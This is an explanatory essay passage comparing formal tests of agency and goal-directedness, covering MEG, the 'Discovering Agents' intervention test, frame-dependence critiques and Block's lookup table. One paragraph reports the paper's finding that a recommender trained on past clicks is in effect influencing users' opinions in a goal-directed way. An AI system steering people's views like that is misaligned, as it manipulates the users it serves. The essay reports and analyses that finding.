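MEG also depends on which outcomes we consider. If we count a system's own actions as the outcome, anything that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the highest possible score, since we can invent a goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is with respect to the text it produces would not be very insightful. Conversely, if we overlook the outcome a system is pursuing, its score will be misleadingly low.

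MEG also cannot distinguish a final goal from a step that is always necessary to reach it. If the cheese is always in the same corner, a mouse that wants the cheese will score at least as high for reaching the corner as for getting the cheese. Someone would have to move the cheese to find out which the mouse wants.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that something is an agent if it would change how it chooses its actions if those actions had different effects. The paper's first example is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is perfect for reducing the flow of water, but it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its prices to make a profit would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become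 more sensitive to them.

Their example is a mouse on ice between two squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9, and the mouse goes where it intends to with a probability of 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. If it sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,*

and if it sets off to the left, its chance is 0.3. Now make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes where it intends only a quarter of the time. The two chances change places, and a mouse that has had time to learn this should set off to the left. If it does, the reason it went right before was that going right usually got it the cheese.

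Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat by supposing that someone replaces the heater with a device that cools the room. The thermostat will switch the cooler on when the room is cold, and leave it on as the room gets colder. It does not adapt, so it isn't an agent. To adapt, it would have to change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, and not just its behaviour. If the heater became weaker, the thermostat would leave it on for longer but would still follow the same rule.

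If the designers had known about the cooling device, however, they would have wired the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by trial and error, because training would have produced a different policy in a different world but the finished policy no longer adapts. This fits Filan's view that whoever designed the bottle cap did the optimising. The same reasoning could be stretched too far, to count a rock together with the plumber who chose it as an agent, although in that case the plumber obviously does all of the adapting.

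A language model is harder to classify. Its weights are fixed after training, but if someone tells it that two buttons have swapped functions, it may press a different one. To the extent that it does, it resembles the humans in *Discovering Agents*, who count as agents because they adapt when someone tells them about a change.

The test can also reveal something unexpected. Earlier researchers had proposed rewarding a recommendation system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than for the user's actual clicks, so that the system would have no incentive to change what people think. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build such a model from records of past clicks. If people had reacted differently to what they saw, the model would have been different, and so would the recommendations. On this test, the system is influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed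 way. Even someone who knew the system's design in detail could learn something from this conclusion.

MacDermott and colleagues object that the method requires someone to label certain parts of a causal model as mechanisms, which determine how the other parts behave, but doesn't define what makes something a mechanism. The method finds an agent in one diagram of a mouse but not in another of essentially the same mouse. They also object that it gives only a yes-or-no result. But they concede that their own measure may not be reliable when circumstances change, and they suggest combining the two approaches.

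*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the definition of Kenton and colleagues and compares systems by how they generate actions, whether they have a model of outcomes, and how they adapt. It describes a thermostat as merely reacting to temperature measurements, with no model of outcomes except what is implicit in its design. Comparing systems on these three points is more useful than giving a single verdict, because an engineer can see what she would have to add.

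### Does the answer depend on who is asking?

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables a model includes. One of their examples is a learning system with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model contains two agents, because the actor tries only to choose the actions for which the critic predicts the most reward, and the critic tries only to predict accurately. A coarser model contains a single agent that seeks reward.

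*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that this is true of agency in general. Its example is a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees, whatever its input. We can describe even this as a goal, so we need a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful, and that principle is part of a frame of reference. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), part of a project to express Dennett's idea in mathematics, even questions whether agents and non-agents can in principle be distinguished in the way such tests assume.

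These arguments are convincing when someone reports a score without saying how she got it, but they don't show that a score is a matter of opinion once she has explained her method. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and travelling at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both are facts. But physicists know how to convert one speed into the other, whereas nobody has a general way to convert a score based on one set of goals and rules into a score based on another. Until someone finds one, researchers can at least try several reasonable sets and report whether the verdict changes. The verdict on the triangle that switched balloons would have changed, giving researchers a reason to ask whether agents can change their minds.

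Most of these methods also remain untested on large systems. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tried theirs only in small grid worlds. MacDermott and colleagues call their own experiments preliminary and warn that the calculation may be intractable for complicated problems.

### Block's lookup table

Even a perfect record of what a system does may not reveal how it does it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a machine that could hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation that would fit into that time. Whenever someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and replies with the next line from it. Nobody could tell its answers from those of an intelligent person, but Block thought that the machine had no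 more intelligence than a toaster and that all the intelligence belonged to its programmers.

Nobody could build such a machine. If an hour of typing comes to 5,000 characters and the keyboard has 30 keys, there are about 10⁷³⁸⁶ possible sequences. Even the tiny fraction that make sense would far outnumber the atoms in the universe. Block replied that the machine need only be possible in principle to refute the view he was criticising, which defines intelligence as a capacity to behave in certain ways.

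A table of this kind would do very well on the numerical tests. Suppose the table controls a robot in a maze and always chooses the best move. Under Orseau and colleagues' method, the odds would strongly favour a goal, because a full description of the table would be enormous. Under MacDermott and colleagues' method, the robot would score the same as one that worked out its route. Kenton and colleagues' test does better, because a table that lists only the best moves for one maze will not adapt if the controls are reversed. But a larger table could also list what to do after every possible experience of reversed controls, and its policy would then appear to adapt. Changing a system's environment reveals more of its behaviour but not its internal workings. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) also warns that systems with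 the same outward behaviour can have very different mechanisms.

The size of a real machine provides some of the missing evidence. There are more than 10⁴⁰ legal chess positions, so a network with a trillion stored numbers can't contain a separate answer for each. If it plays well in positions that were not in its training data, it must be working out its moves. This rules out Block's table but not a large collection of heuristics. Researchers have to intervene inside the network to tell heuristics from planning, as they did when they patched Leela's activations.

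### Scores and experience

These formulas contain only actions, outcomes, probabilities and values, so they leave out experience. "Value" here means how much an outcome counts towards a supposed goal, not how pleasant it is. Two people who disagree about whether a thermostat has a faint experience of warmth can enter the same temperatures and switchings into every formula, and they will get the same scores. A score of 0 would not rule out experience, since a paralysed woman who can affect nothing in the room may still be in pain.

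Chalmers's test would have the two of them give up the word "experience" and its synonyms, such as "feels" and "conscious". They might then find nothing left to disagree about, which would usually be a sign that the dispute was verbal. But "experience" may be one of the basic words for which the test fails, like "good" in the language with only one moral word, so being unable to state a disagreement would not show that they had agreed all along.
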